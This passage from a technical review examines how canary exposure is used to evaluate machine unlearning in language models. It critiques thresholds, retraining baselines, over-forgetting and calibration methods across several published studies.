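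Passing does not prove that the two distributions are identical, because a statistical test can reject a match but cannot confirm one, as Carlini and colleagues note in another context. The survey *Unlearning Imperative* (2025) describes a high p-value in a comparison of two models on the forget set as a sign of successful unlearning, but a small test can easily give a high p-value. With only ten canaries, the standard error of the mean exposure is 0.46, so a mean of 2.2 would be within two standard errors of chance. Even if none of 100 canaries remains memorised, the true failure rate for similar canaries could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. That figure assumes that the method succeeds or fails independently on each canary. But canaries in one model share the same weights, so a claim about the method in general needs several training and unlearning runs.

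### The control for ordinary forgetting

Exposure also falls when a model continues training on data that does not contain the canary. Many unlearning methods include ordinary training on the retain set, so part of the fall in exposure may come from that training rather than from the step that targets the forget set.

Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, measured forgetting with pairs of models. They trained only one model in each pair on extra examples, then continued training both on the same ordinary data. As training went on, they tracked how well an attack could still detect the extra examples.

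In a speech recognition model, canaries that had appeared 20 times had these average exposures after the researchers removed them from the training data:

| Training steps since removal | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0 |
| 10,000 | 5.6 |
| 50,000 | about 2 |

The first 10,000 steps made the canaries about 330 times as hard to guess, although nobody had tried to unlearn them. After 50,000 steps, their exposure was only slightly above chance. The researchers also planted a batch of random sequences in the training data of a language model with 110 million parameters. Their exposure reached about 2 and returned to 1 within 10,000 steps, but this is weaker evidence because the model had memorised so little.

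How fast a model forgets an example depends on how often the example appeared in training and on the learning rate. Canaries with more copies started with higher exposure, and their exposure took longer to fall to a given level. In an image classifier, examples that appeared ten times were still easier to detect after about 20,000 steps than examples that appeared once were after 200. When the learning rate dropped to a tenth of its previous value, the model forgot examples from just before the drop more slowly than examples from just after it, because the later updates were too small to quickly overwrite what the model had learned from the earlier examples.

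Later studies found similar effects in newer models. The *Hubble* project trained six one-billion-parameter models and planted text at different stages of training. The models could forget sensitive text that stopped appearing, and the researchers recommend placing such text early. *Unmasking the Secret Code* likewise found that, at a constant learning rate, canaries inserted early in the training of Qwen3-1.7B had a lower median exposure (3.26) than those inserted late (6.80). A falling learning rate can reverse this order, as it did in GPT-OSS-20B.

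The control canaries cannot correct for ordinary forgetting if they remain in the retain set, because further training on that set reinforces the model's memorisation of them. The tester needs another control, a copy of the original model that trains on the same retain data, for the same number of steps and at the same learning rate, but without the step that targets the forget set. If the exposure of the forget canaries falls from 12 to 1.1 with the full method and to 1.3 in this copy, ordinary training accounts for almost all of the fall. If it falls only to 9 in the copy, the targeted step accounts for most of the fall.

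This control matters for judging a method, because a method that relies on ordinary forgetting may fail when the developer can run only a few extra steps. It does not affect whether a particular model passes, which depends only on whether that model's canaries are at chance level. However, a return to chance level does not mean that every trace has gone. In another experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, an attacker who knew the exact training data and the order of the batches could repeat the training with and without the extra examples. After 95 epochs, this attacker could tell with 97% accuracy whether a small image classifier had trained on examples from the fifth epoch.

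## What three unlearning studies measured with exposure

Between 2020 and 2024, three groups of researchers tested unlearning methods by measuring exposure before and after unlearning. All three reported success and treated lower exposure as better. In at least two of the studies, the best-scoring methods appear to have over-forgotten, producing models that gave the removed text a lower probability than a model retrained without it would.

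### Forsaken and the threshold of 10

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Learn to Forget*, introduced a method called Forsaken. They designed it mainly for classifiers, which output a probability for each of a fixed set of categories. A classifier is usually more confident about examples it trained on, so Forsaken changes the weights until the outputs on the forget set resemble the outputs on data the model has never seen. It works in rounds:

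1. An optimiser, called the mask gradient generator, proposes a change to every weight.
2. Forsaken subtracts a multiple of this change from the weights.
3. The updated model classifies every example in the forget set.
4. The optimiser compares these outputs with the model's average outputs on unseen examples, and adjusts its next proposal to bring the two closer together.

The quantity it minimises is

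distance(outputs on forget set, average outputs on unseen data) + λ × Σ w × |change in weight|

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The second term limits damage to the rest of the model. Each weight has its own w, which is large if changing that weight would strongly affect the loss on a small sample of data to be kept, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Unlike gradient ascent, this objective has a natural stopping point, because the distance is smallest when the forget set looks like unseen data.

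Liu and colleagues' own measure of success, the forgetting rate, is less suited to detecting over-forgetting. It takes the examples that a membership inference attack classifies as training data before unlearning, and gives the net share that the attack no longer classifies that way afterwards. A rate of 100% counts as complete success, but retrained models do not reach it. When the researchers removed ordinary film reviews from a classifier, retraining scored 84.8% and Forsaken 94.0%. Forsaken scored higher than retraining in 9 of 11 such comparisons. The researchers present this as a strength, but it means that the attack classifies fewer of the deleted examples as training data after unlearning than after retraining, which is a sign of over-forgetting.

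The paper on Forsaken, an unlearning method, used exposure to test it on a language model. The researchers planted 100 canaries in the Penn Treebank, trained a two-layer LSTM on it, and then used Forsaken to make the model forget all 100. They estimated exposure from a fitted skew-normal curve and plotted the average at different stages of the procedure. Average exposure fell as the forgetting rate rose. They conclude that Forsaken greatly reduces the risk of extraction, because Carlini and colleagues report that a sequence with exposure below 10 has a negligible chance of being extracted.

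Carlini and colleagues give no such threshold. The number 10 may come from their Smart Compose experiment, where canaries at about that exposure were still far from extractable, but those canaries contained random words from a large vocabulary. The risk at an exposure of 10 depends on the number of possible secrets:

| Random part | Ceiling in bits | Rank at an exposure of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Four digits | 13.3 | about 10 |
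| Six digits | 19.9 | about 980 |
| Nine digits | 29.9 | about 980,000 |
| Sixteen digits | 53.2 | about 10 trillion |

Someone who could check guesses would find the four-digit code within about ten tries. The claim is more reasonable for nine digits, at least for a single canary, because a search for the most likely number would return one of the many numbers the model rates as more likely than the canary.

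The claim is weaker for an average over 100 canaries. Suppose 25 nine-digit canaries still rank first, with exposures of about 30, and the other 75 are at chance level. The average exposure is 8.6, which passes the test even though a quarter of the secrets can still be extracted.

The test shows that Forsaken weakens memorisation, but an exposure just under 10 does not show that the canaries are back at chance level. An unseen canary reaches an exposure of 9 only about once in 500 times, so a canary at 9 is very probably still memorised. The researchers describe neither a retrained language model nor control canaries for this experiment, so it is unclear how much of the fall in exposure came from general damage to the model.

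The threshold matters because the researchers base practical advice on it. In one image experiment, raising λ from 10 to 100 reduced the loss of accuracy from 3.3 to 1.1 percentage points, but lowered the forgetting rate from 98.3% to 79.0%. Citing the exposure test, they argue that a forgetting rate as low as 80% still prevents leaks, and they recommend a high penalty unless the developer has a strict forgetting requirement. A developer who followed this advice could stop unlearning while some secrets were still easy to recover.

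### Telephone numbers in "Alice in Wonderland"

In *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021, revised 2023), Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues replace a text with another rather than only removing it. They estimate how the weights would have differed if the model had trained on the replacement, and give two ways to calculate the change in one step.

The first-order update is

change in weights = −τ × (gradient on replacement text − gradient on original text)

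This update combines an ordinary training step on the replacement with a gradient ascent step on the original. The researcher has to choose τ, the unlearning rate, which sets the size of the update.

The second-order update replaces τ with information about the shape of the loss:

change in weights = −H⁻¹ × (gradient on replacement text − gradient on original text)

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. For a model with a single weight, H is the curvature of the loss. If the curvature is 50 and the replacement changes the slope by 2, the lowest point of the loss moves by about −2/50, or −0.04. The first-order update would move the weight by −0.02 with a τ of 0.01 and by −0.2 with a τ of 0.1, so it can fall short or overshoot depending on τ.

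The researchers prove that the second-order update, with suitable random noise in training, gives certified unlearning for models with a strongly convex loss. The proof does not cover neural networks. The full Hessian of the network they tested would have about 10^13 entries, so they had to approximate its inverse, and they used exposure to check whether the updates still worked.

They trained a two-layer LSTM with 3.3 million parameters on "Alice in Wonderland", one character at a time. Into the text they inserted many copies of the sentence "My telephone number is (s)! said Alice", where (s) was a string of 5, 10, 15 or 20 digits. After training, the planted number was the model's most likely completion. To unlearn it, they replaced the digits with a phrase of the same length, such as "taken" for five digits or "the capital of paris" for twenty. They compared the two updates with retraining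 and with fine-tuning, which here meant one more epoch of ordinary training on the corrected text. The table adds the ceiling for each length to their results:

| Digits | Ceiling | Original model | After fine-tuning | Retraining, as listed | Either update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.6 | 43 ± 19 | 39 ± 21 | 0 | below 0.001 |
| 10 | 33.2 | 70 ± 26 | 31 ± 44 | 0 | below 0.001 |
| 15 | 49.8 | 109 ± 16 | 50 ± 50 | 0 | below 0.001 |
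| 20 | 66.4 | 99 ± 52 | 57 ± 73 | 0 | below 0.001 |

#### The values before unlearning

All four averages for the original model are above the ceiling, which is impossible for exposure computed from an actual rank. Warnecke and colleagues do not say how they estimated exposure, but extrapolation from a fitted curve is the only likely explanation. They scored 10 million of the 10^15 possible fifteen-digit numbers for a graph, and a sample of that size cannot give an exposure above 23.3. A larger alphabet cannot explain the results either, because five characters would need an alphabet of almost 400 symbols to have a ceiling of 43 bits.

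On a normal curve, an exposure of 109 lies about 12 standard deviations below the mean, while the lowest of 10 million samples would lie only about 5 below. At that distance, the exposure estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. The original values are good evidence that the planted numbers ranked first or very close to it, but they do not show that the model memorised fifteen digits more strongly than ten.

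#### Fine-tuning

The researchers conclude that fine-tuning is unreliable, and the data support this conclusion. For the three longer numbers, the spread in exposure across runs is at least as large as the average, so it must have been very low in some runs and very high in others. The researchers report that the outcome depended on the order of the training data, and that more epochs would not easily solve the problem.

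Fine-tuning also serves as a rough control for ordinary forgetting. The model often still had the number memorised after one more epoch on text without it, so the much larger fall in exposure after the two updates must have come mainly from their targeted step.

#### Why retraining should not score zero

The comparison with retraining is wrong. Warnecke and colleagues state that retraining gives an exposure of zero "by design", because the retrained model never sees the number. But a number the model has never seen should have a median exposure of 1 and a mean of about 1.44. The reported zero, which does not vary between runs, was therefore almost certainly assumed rather than measured.

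This error hides a difference between the updates and retraining. Both updates appear to match the retrained model exactly, when they actually left the number much less likely than retraining normally would. The researchers also describe a fifteen-digit number as close to the centre of the distribution after unlearning, although its exposure was between 0.01 and 0.3, depending on the replacement phrase. The centre is at an exposure of 1:

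| Exposure | Alternatives at least as likely | Guesses needed from the bottom, for five digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50,000 |
| 0.3 | 81% | about 19,000 |
| 0.01 | 99.3% | about 690 |
| 0.001 | 99.93% | about 69 |

A number with an exposure of 0.3 ranks a little low but well within the range expected of an unseen number, while one with an exposure of 0.01 is in the bottom 1%. An unseen number has an exposure below 0.001 only about once in 1,400 times, yet both updates produced such values at all four lengths. With an exposure below 0.001, someone searching from the bottom of the ranking would find the five-digit number within about 69 guesses.

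The researchers selected their results in a way that made over-forgetting more likely. They tried three replacement phrases for each number and reported the one with the lowest exposure. They also propose using exposure to choose τ. If the target is zero exposure, both choices favour updates that make the number too unlikely. A tester could instead plant many numbers, choose the settings that bring the whole group closest to the chance distribution, and then check those settings on numbers not used to choose them.

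However, some of the apparent over-forgetting may be a measurement error. The researchers plot the number's scores before and after unlearning against a single histogram of other digit strings. The unlearning updates train the model to predict words after "My telephone number is", which probably makes every digit string less likely in that position. If the researchers scored the other strings only with the original model, the planted number would seem to fall in rank even if its true rank had not changed. Rescoring all the strings with the unlearned model would rule out this error.

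#### The extraction threshold

Warnecke and colleagues also misstate the rule for extraction. They write that if there are r possible sequences, a sequence with an exposure below r cannot be extracted. For five digits, r is 100,000, so even the original model would count as safe. The threshold should be about log2 r, or 16.6 bits. This is probably a slip and does not affect their conclusion, because the exposures after unlearning are also far below the correct threshold.

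Their claim that the updates prevent extraction by a search for the most likely number is therefore well supported. The model's completions also support it, since after the second-order update the model continued the canary sentence with words in the style of the novel rather than with digits or the replacement phrase. The first-order update was also about a thousand times as fast as retraining, with only a slight loss of accuracy when fewer than 1,000 data points changed. But the study does not show that the updated model behaves like a retrained one, because the researchers did not measure exposure in a retrained model.

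### Ordinary text compared with court documents

In *Second-Order Information Matters*, Gu, Sultana and colleagues (2024) argue that canaries are too easy a test because they are unlike the rest of the training data, so a method may be able to remove them without disturbing much else. They therefore unlearned ordinary training examples, in batches of 128, from two families of openly available language models, GPT-Neo and OPT, each in sizes of 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters.

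They proposed two methods. Fisher Removal resembles the second-order update of Warnecke and colleagues, but has no replacement text:

new weights = old weights + γ × H⁻¹ × (gradient on forget set)

This is gradient ascent adjusted for the shape of the loss on the retain set. The weights move further in directions where that loss is flat than in directions where it is steep. The researchers estimate H from 1,024 gradients and keep only small blocks along its diagonal, which makes the calculation practical for models of this size.

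Fisher Forgetting adds noise to the weights, with more noise where the retain-set loss is flat. The formula contains no gradient from the forget set, so the noise does not target the deleted examples.

To measure exposure, Gu and colleagues ranked each deleted example against 1,000 sequences of the same length from a collection of European Court of Human Rights documents. They then reported the average change in exposure after unlearning. The following results are for OPT-125M and 128 examples from Piqa, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, such as how to separate an egg yolk using a water bottle:

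| Method | Change in exposure (bits) | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | −0.02 | +1.14 |
| One more epoch on the retain set | +0.07 | +0.27 |
| Gradient ascent | −3.32 | −10.29 |
| Fisher Removal | −4.84 | −5.62 |
| Fisher Forgetting | −0.02 | −0.17 |

The researchers conclude that Fisher Removal gives a stronger guarantee of removal than retraining in this and every other Piqa comparison. But they define optimal unlearning as producing a model indistinguishable from one that never saw the forget set, and by that definition no method can do better than retraining.

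Fisher Removal over-forgot the deleted examples, multiplying their typical rank by about 29, compared with about 1.01 for retraining. Over-forgetting also distorts the overall rankings, which place both Fisher Removal and gradient ascent above retraining at forgetting.

#### What the mismatched references do

There is a separate problem with the court-document results. Fisher Removal reduced average exposure by 4.84 bits, and exposure cannot fall below about 0, so the average must have been at least 4.84 before removal. Retraining reduced it by only 0.02, so the deleted questions had an average exposure of at least 4.82 in a model that had never trained on them. Properly matched references would give an average of about 1.44.

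The gap is even larger for MathQA, a set of mathematics problems. In OPT-125M, gradient ascent reduced exposure by 6.49 bits, while retraining reduced it by 0.01. The retrained model's average exposure must therefore have been at least 6.48 bits, out of a maximum of 9.97.

This is probably because a model trained on thousands of household questions assigns a higher probability to another household question than to a passage from a court judgment, whether or not it has seen that particular question. Exposure in this experiment mostly measures how well the model has learned the general kind of text, and memorisation of the individual example affects it only slightly.

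This also explains why one more epoch on the retain set often increased the exposure of the deleted examples, by up to 1.14 bits on Piqa. The researchers seem puzzled by this result and take it to mean that fine-tuning exposes the deleted examples further. But the extra epoch trained the model on other Piqa questions, which would make all such questions more likely relative to court documents. Held-out Piqa questions would have been better references, because this training would make them more likely to the same degree.

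A method that damages the model's general knowledge of Piqa questions will reduce the exposure of all of them, including any it was not meant to remove. Fisher Removal lowered OPT-125M's accuracy by 5.62 percentage points, so such damage may account for at least some of the fall in exposure. The comparison with retraining still shows that the method lowered the exposure of the deleted questions too much, but not whether the effect was specific to them.

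Judging the methods by their distance from retraining reverses the ranking. Fisher Forgetting, which the researchers rank fourth out of five for forgetting, is then the closest method in 9 of the 12 Piqa comparisons. This is not good evidence that it works, because retraining changed exposure by at most 0.22 bits in any of the 12 cases. The original model, with no unlearning, would also have had an exposure very close to the retrained model's. The test can detect serious over-forgetting, but it can hardly distinguish successful unlearning from no unlearning.

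#### Other evidence in the study

The researchers also ran an extraction test, which avoids the problem of choosing references. They trained the two smallest models for 15 further epochs on medical records or Enron emails and chose 128 longer texts from each set. They then gave the models the first ten tokens of each text, ten times over, and counted the memorised texts:

| Method | Medical records (GPT-Neo / OPT) | Enron emails (GPT-Neo / OPT) |
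|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 16 / 15 | 20 / 22 |
| Retraining | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| One more epoch on the retain set | 16 / 15 | 20 / 22 |
| Gradient ascent | 8 / 7 | 9 / 10 |
| Fisher Removal | 4 / 4 | 5 / 5 |
| Fisher Forgetting | 8 / 7 | 8 / 10 |

Here Fisher Removal did worse than retraining because about a quarter of the memorised texts remained. The exposure results come from other datasets, so the two tests do not directly contradict each other. But together they suggest a method can reduce average exposure too much and still fail to remove the most strongly memorised texts.

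Gu and colleagues attribute the remaining medical texts to stock phrases that many records share, such as "tolerated the procedure well". This cannot be the whole explanation, because the retrained model also saw those phrases in the other records, and the table lists no memorised texts for it.

As further evidence for Fisher Removal, the study compares the distribution of last-layer weights in GPT-Neo-125M after each unlearning method with the distribution after retraining. The Kullback–Leibler divergence was 425 for Fisher Removal, 4,174 for Fisher Forgetting and about 1.2 million for gradient ascent. This suggests that gradient ascent changed the weights drastically. It is weak evidence that the other two models resemble the retrained one, because the distribution ignores which weight has which value. Shuffling all the weights in the layer would ruin the model without changing their distribution.

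In a last experiment, the researchers removed every example with an exposure above 6 from a set of school science questions and retrained GPT-Neo-125M on the rest. Some of the remaining examples then rose above 6. The researchers think this confirms the onion effect, in which removing the most vulnerable examples makes others vulnerable. It may, but exposure also varies between training runs on identical data, so some examples would probably have risen above 6 anyway. A second run on the full dataset would show how many.

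### Later tests

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to report the exposure of planted canaries in bits both before and after unlearning. The closest earlier result is in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method*, where the average exposure of canaries stayed above 1 after one pass of gradient ascent, on a scale where chance level is 0.

*DEPN* (2023) measured exposure for private details instead of planted canaries. Its method is to identify neurons associated with private information in a fine-tuned BERT model and edit them. The average exposure of 20 phone numbers fell as more neurons were edited, but the model's perplexity on held-out text rose noticeably. As with Fisher Removal, part of the fall in exposure could therefore be due to general damage to the model.

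A more recent study planted canaries but measured how often the model recalled them. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) examined a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The unlearning method was negative preference optimisation (NPO), a gentler relative of gradient ascent. With 60 canaries, and an increasing amount of unlearning (K), the results were:

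| K | Canary in the answer | Canary in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88% | 87% |
| 400 | 73% | 85% |
| 800 | 68% | 85% |
| 1,600 | 60% | 83% |

Unlearning made the canaries less common in the model's answers but hardly less common in its reasoning. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with text that did not contain the canary, the answers also contained it less often, although the change in length and style may account for part of this. An exposure test on such a model should therefore score the secret in both the reasoning and the answer. If the tester scores only the answer, the secret may seem to be disappearing while the model still writes it out in its reasoning.

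The assumption that lower is always better has also survived. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text, ranks the true value of a personal detail among plausible alternatives and converts the rank to a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (number of candidates − rank) / (number of candidates − 1)

Unlike exposure in bits, this scale makes differences in the bottom half of the ranking easy to see. But the benchmark counts a score of 0, the lowest probability, as effective unlearning. If the true value is no more plausible than the alternatives, a model that has never seen it should score 50 on average, so a score of 0 for every person would suggest over-forgetting.

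## Applying exposure to ordinary training text

A real email or news article does not come from a known randomness space, so there is no natural set of comparable sequences to rank it against.

Some text is also easy to predict for a model that never trained on it. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of counting from 1 to 1,000, which many language models can probably do without having trained on that exact string. Ordinary sentences vary widely in how predictable they are. Baluta and colleagues scored three sets of 512 sentences with a translation model that had not trained on them. The average loss was about 42 nats, with a standard deviation of about 33 (a nat, the unit for natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits).

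A test for ordinary text therefore needs an estimate of how the model would have scored the text without training on it. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) defines memorisation as a model's expected performance on an example when the training set contains it, minus its expected performance when the training set does not. The measures below apply the same kind of subtraction to a text's position among other texts.

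### Generalised exposure

Baluta and colleagues start with a set of reference texts that are not in the training data. They replace the rank with a soft score, g:

g = average over the references of: loss on the text / (loss on the text + loss on the reference)

A g near 0 means that the text is much likelier than the references, and a g of 0.5 means that it is about as likely. The paper's prose describes g as the share of references with a higher loss than the text, but the formula gives the reverse, since g rises with the text's own loss. The next table compares g with a hard ranking when every reference has a loss of 20:

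| Loss on the text | g | Share of references at least as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 19 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 21 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 1 |

Generalised exposure compares g in two models:

**generalised exposure = ln(average g under the retrained model) − ln(average g under the unlearned model)**

The averages are over repeated training runs. If g is 0.5 under the retrained model and 0.3 under the unlearned one, the result is ln(0.5/0.3), or 0.51 nats of remaining memory. An easy sentence with a g of 0.3 in both models scores 0, so its simplicity no longer counts as memorisation.

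A negative value means over-forgetting. If g is 0.7 under the unlearned model, the result is −0.34.

The absolute value of generalised exposure is also a lower bound on the epsilon of unlearning. Baluta and colleagues leave out the small allowance, so the average of any score between 0 and 1, such as g, can differ between unlearning and retraining by a factor of at most e^epsilon. A result of 0.51 therefore implies that epsilon is at least 0.51 but, as with the bound from median exposure, a low result does not show that epsilon is small. The bound is only approximate in practice because it concerns averages over many runs, and the main experiment used one original model and one model trained without the test examples.

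Because g depends on the ratio of losses, it can miss a difference that a ranking would detect. Suppose unseen texts of a certain length have a mean loss of 300 nats with a standard deviation of 10, and the model's loss on a training text is 260. That loss is four standard deviations below the mean, which corresponds to an exposure of about 15 bits. But g is 260/560, or 0.46, and generalised exposure is only 0.07.

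General damage to the model can also look like forgetting. If a text has a loss of 10 and the references have a loss of 20, adding 30 to every loss raises g from 0.33 to 0.44. If g is 0.5 for the retrained model, generalised exposure falls from 0.41 to 0.12, although the ranking of the losses is unchanged.

The measure is also less sensitive to over-forgetting than to remaining memory. Since g cannot exceed 1, generalised exposure cannot fall below −0.69 when the retrained value is 0.5. A tester can correct this by repeating the calculation with 1 − g, which also lies between 0 and 1 and so gives another valid bound. If g is 0.9 after unlearning, with the same retrained value, the original formula gives a bound of 0.59 and the calculation with 1 − g gives 1.61.

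### Relative exposure

Generalised exposure requires a retrained model. Baluta and colleagues propose relative exposure for cases where retraining takes too much computation. It estimates the retrained value from similar texts that were not in the training data:

**relative exposure = log2(average g of similar unseen texts under the original model) − log2(average g of the deleted text under the unlearned model)**

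This formula uses base-2 logarithms, so values of 0.5 and 0.3 give 0.74 bits, or 0.51 nats. The tester can find similar texts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes for each text. Texts with similar content have embeddings that are close together.

The method assumes that the similar texts are as predictable as the deleted text would be in a retrained model. It also assumes that training on the deleted text hardly changed the model's predictions for the similar texts, which may be false if they are near copies of a sentence that appeared 100 times. If that training lowered their g from 0.5 to 0.4, relative exposure would be 0.42 bits instead of 0.74, and the test would miss almost half of the remaining memory.

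Baluta and colleagues plotted both measures for ordinary sentences before and after unlearning, and concluded that relative exposure is a good substitute. This evidence comes from a single trained model. Ghosh and colleagues checked a similar shortcut in artificial languages with known grammars. Strings that the grammar generates equally often had similar losses on average, so an unseen string could stand in for a retrained model. In real text, nobody knows how often a sentence should occur, so the tester has to judge similarity more roughly.

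### Random strings compared with ordinary sentences

Baluta and colleagues tested gradient ascent on T5-base, a 220-million-parameter model they trained to translate between English and German. They added their three sets of random strings to 4.6 million sentence pairs, along with three sets of 512 ordinary examples, which likewise appeared 1, 10 and 100 times. They used the 3,003 examples in the dataset's test split as references for the ordinary examples.

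The comparison model trained on none of the six sets, whereas a true retrained model would have trained on the five sets that a given experiment did not remove. The researchers consider the difference negligible, and all the added copies made up only about 2.4% of the training data.

In each experiment, they removed one set with 16 steps of gradient ascent, using 32 examples per step. After every step they measured generalised exposure and the BLEU score, which rates translations by their overlap with human ones. The model began with a BLEU score of about 26, a level at which translations convey the gist but contain grammatical errors.

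Random strings were harder to forget than ordinary sentences, but removing them reduced translation quality only slightly. The exposure of ordinary sentences quickly fell to its minimum, and translation quality fell with it. A model trained without those sentences translates about as well as the original, so the loss came from the unlearning method and was not a necessary result of forgetting.

To find out why, the researchers measured the exposure of just over 420 training sentences that were similar to the deleted ones but not in the forget set. It fell too, even before translation quality did. The exposure of similar sentences outside the training data changed by at most about 0.1, and the researchers conclude that unlearning hardly affected them.

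That conclusion does not follow, because the unseen sentences came from the reference set. If unlearning had harmed every unseen sentence equally, each would have kept its rank and its g would have stayed near 0.5. The researchers also found that BLEU fell on the test set.

The average exposure also did not show that, after all 16 steps, the losses on the deleted sentences had a skewed distribution quite unlike the one in the comparison model. Stopping at the first step where average exposure was below 0.5 generally gave a closer match, so the researchers suggest stopping early. As with canaries, the stopping rule should limit errors in both directions.

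A later paper, *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025), helps to explain the damage. It proves that if the forget set is drawn at random from the data, a retrained model's accuracy on that set is unlikely to differ from its accuracy on test data by more than a certain amount. Pushing performance on the forget set far below performance on the test data therefore moves the model away from the retrained one. In one experiment, some runs that combined gradient ascent with ordinary training forgot the data without breaking the model, but removing 0.2% of the data took about a quarter of the computation needed for retraining.

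*Confess What You Know* (2026) examines what happens when a forget set mixes memorised text with text the model has never seen. For a small step of gradient ascent,

change in retain-set loss ≈ step size × (forget-set gradient · retain-set gradient)

The dot product is large when the two gradients point in similar directions. The gradient from memorised text overlapped little with the retain-set gradient, while the gradient from never-seen text overlapped with it broadly and caused most of the damage. An ordinary sentence that appeared once in millions is probably closer to never-seen text. The model has little specific memory of it to remove, so gradient ascent mostly weakens what the model has learned about patterns the sentence shares with other text.

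### Correcting for how predictable a text is

Calibration means correcting a memorisation score for how predictable the text is anyway. *TRAP* describes most such scores as comparing the model's probability for a text with its probability under a reference, and shows that the choice of reference determines what counts as memorisation. All knowledge of the language counts if the reference is uniform guessing, while learning the subject matter still counts if the reference is a general language model, even when the model being tested has memorised no particular record.

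The paper's own reference is a model trained in the same way on the other half of the data. The researchers split the records at random, train one model on each half, and subtract the log-probabilities that the two models give to the same tokens. This cancels the effect of anything both models learn. Averaged over many splits, the difference equals counterfactual memorisation for a training set that contains each record half the time. A single pair of models is enough to compute the difference, but the result is noisy.

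Liu, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *ExpShield*, apply calibration to exposure itself. Their aim is to protect web pages by inserting invisible text that makes a model less likely to memorise the visible words. They needed a measure of risk for one ordinary text, and argue that plain exposure overstates it because common phrases rank high without any memorisation. Their measure, instance exploitation, is

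**exposure under the model trained on the text − exposure under a model trained on everything else**

Suppose a text ranks 50th among 1,000 candidates in the model trained without it and 10th in the model trained on it. Its plain exposure in the second model is log2(1,000/10), or 6.6 bits, but it already had 4.3 bits in the first. Training on the text improved its rank by a factor of five, so its instance exploitation is the remaining 2.3 bits, or 1.6 nats in the paper's units.

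To use this measure for unlearning, a tester can replace the trained model with the unlearned one. The formula is then the same as generalised exposure, with a hard ranking instead of g. Liu, Tran and colleagues count any value of zero or below as a perfect defence, which is reasonable for protecting a web page but not for judging unlearning.

They also state that if training is differentially private, instance exploitation is at most epsilon, except with a small probability. Strictly, the guarantee limits rank shares averaged over training runs, as in the bound of Baluta and colleagues. Two separately trained models can rank a text differently by chance even if epsilon is 0.

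Training a new model for every text is impractical, so the researchers trained one reference model without any of the protected texts. When every text was protected, they used the model from before fine-tuning as the reference. For GPT-2 on medical text, this gave almost the same exposures as leaving out one text at a time. With protection, every protected text in that experiment had an exploitation below 0.5 nats.

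Without protection, texts that already ranked high in the reference model had higher exploitation. The researchers take this to mean that naturally exposed texts are more vulnerable to memorisation. The logarithm in the exposure formula may account for some of the pattern. If losses are normally distributed, lowering a text's loss by half a standard deviation raises its exposure by 0.5 nats if the text starts in the middle of the ranking, but by 1.3 nats if it starts two standard deviations below the mean.

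Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, avoid training a second model. They split a text into an opening and a continuation, and compute

probability of the continuation after its own opening / average probability after random openings from the training data

A model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because the name is common everywhere, and the ratio is then low. In the largest Llama and OPT models tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that a standard test labels as memorised were common in this sense. The figure was about 40% for a set of sequences that each occurred only once in the training data.

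For 50 sequences from Wikipedia, the ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorisation, which the researchers measured by retraining a small GPT-2 model without each sequence. The agreement is only moderate, perhaps partly because the ratio corrects for how common a continuation is, but not for how well it follows from its opening. After "4,309, 4,310, 4,311", a model that can count will give "4,312, 4,313" a high probability. The same numbers are very unlikely after a random opening, so the ratio would be high even if the model had never been trained on the sequence.

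### Comparing a text with its neighbours

Another way to calibrate with a single model is to compare its score for an example with its scores for slightly different versions of it. *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* (2023) did this with synthetic variants of a text. Its attack performed up to 100% better than attacks whose reference models had trained on realistic outside data.

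Rita, Zhang and Tramèr developed the idea for image classifiers in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026). They calculate the mean and standard deviation of the model's scores on an image's neighbours, and use these to measure how far the image's own score lies above its neighbours' scores. This assumes that scores change smoothly between similar images, so that an unseen neighbour gets about the same score as the image would get from a model not trained on that image.

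Choosing the right distance is difficult. If the model has memorised an image, it also gives high scores to very close variants, which hides the memorisation. The scores of distant variants don't indicate how hard the original is. The best distance varies between images, and the researchers found no reliable way to choose it in advance. They eased the problem by scoring the variants with an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before it had memorised much.

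The next table gives the share of training images that each method identified at a false positive rate of 0.1%, for models without any privacy defence:

| Basis for the decision | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all images | 23.4% | 22.9% |
| Synthetic neighbours and an early checkpoint | 85.0% | 79.1% |
| Models trained without the image | 97.0% | 91.3% |

The test conditions favoured the attack, because the researchers gave the test images wrong labels to increase memorisation and reported the best result over several ways of generating neighbours. With differentially private training, the neighbour method found 2.5% of the CIFAR-10 images, compared with 12.2% for models trained without it. The researchers have not tested the method on language models.

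A tester could turn the approach into an exposure test by ranking a text among its altered versions. But changing words usually makes a sentence less natural, so the original may rank near the top even if the model was never trained on it. Kouam and colleagues had the opposite problem with records of movement, where the altered versions seemed easier to predict than the real ones. The tester could measure such a bias by repeating the same ranking with a model from before fine-tuning.

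Unlearning a sentence by gradient ascent probably also makes its close variants less likely, as it did for similar training sentences in the experiment by Baluta and colleagues. The probabilities of the sentence and its variants could then fall together, and ranking the sentence among them would not reveal that the model had forgotten too much.

### Checking the references against a retrained model

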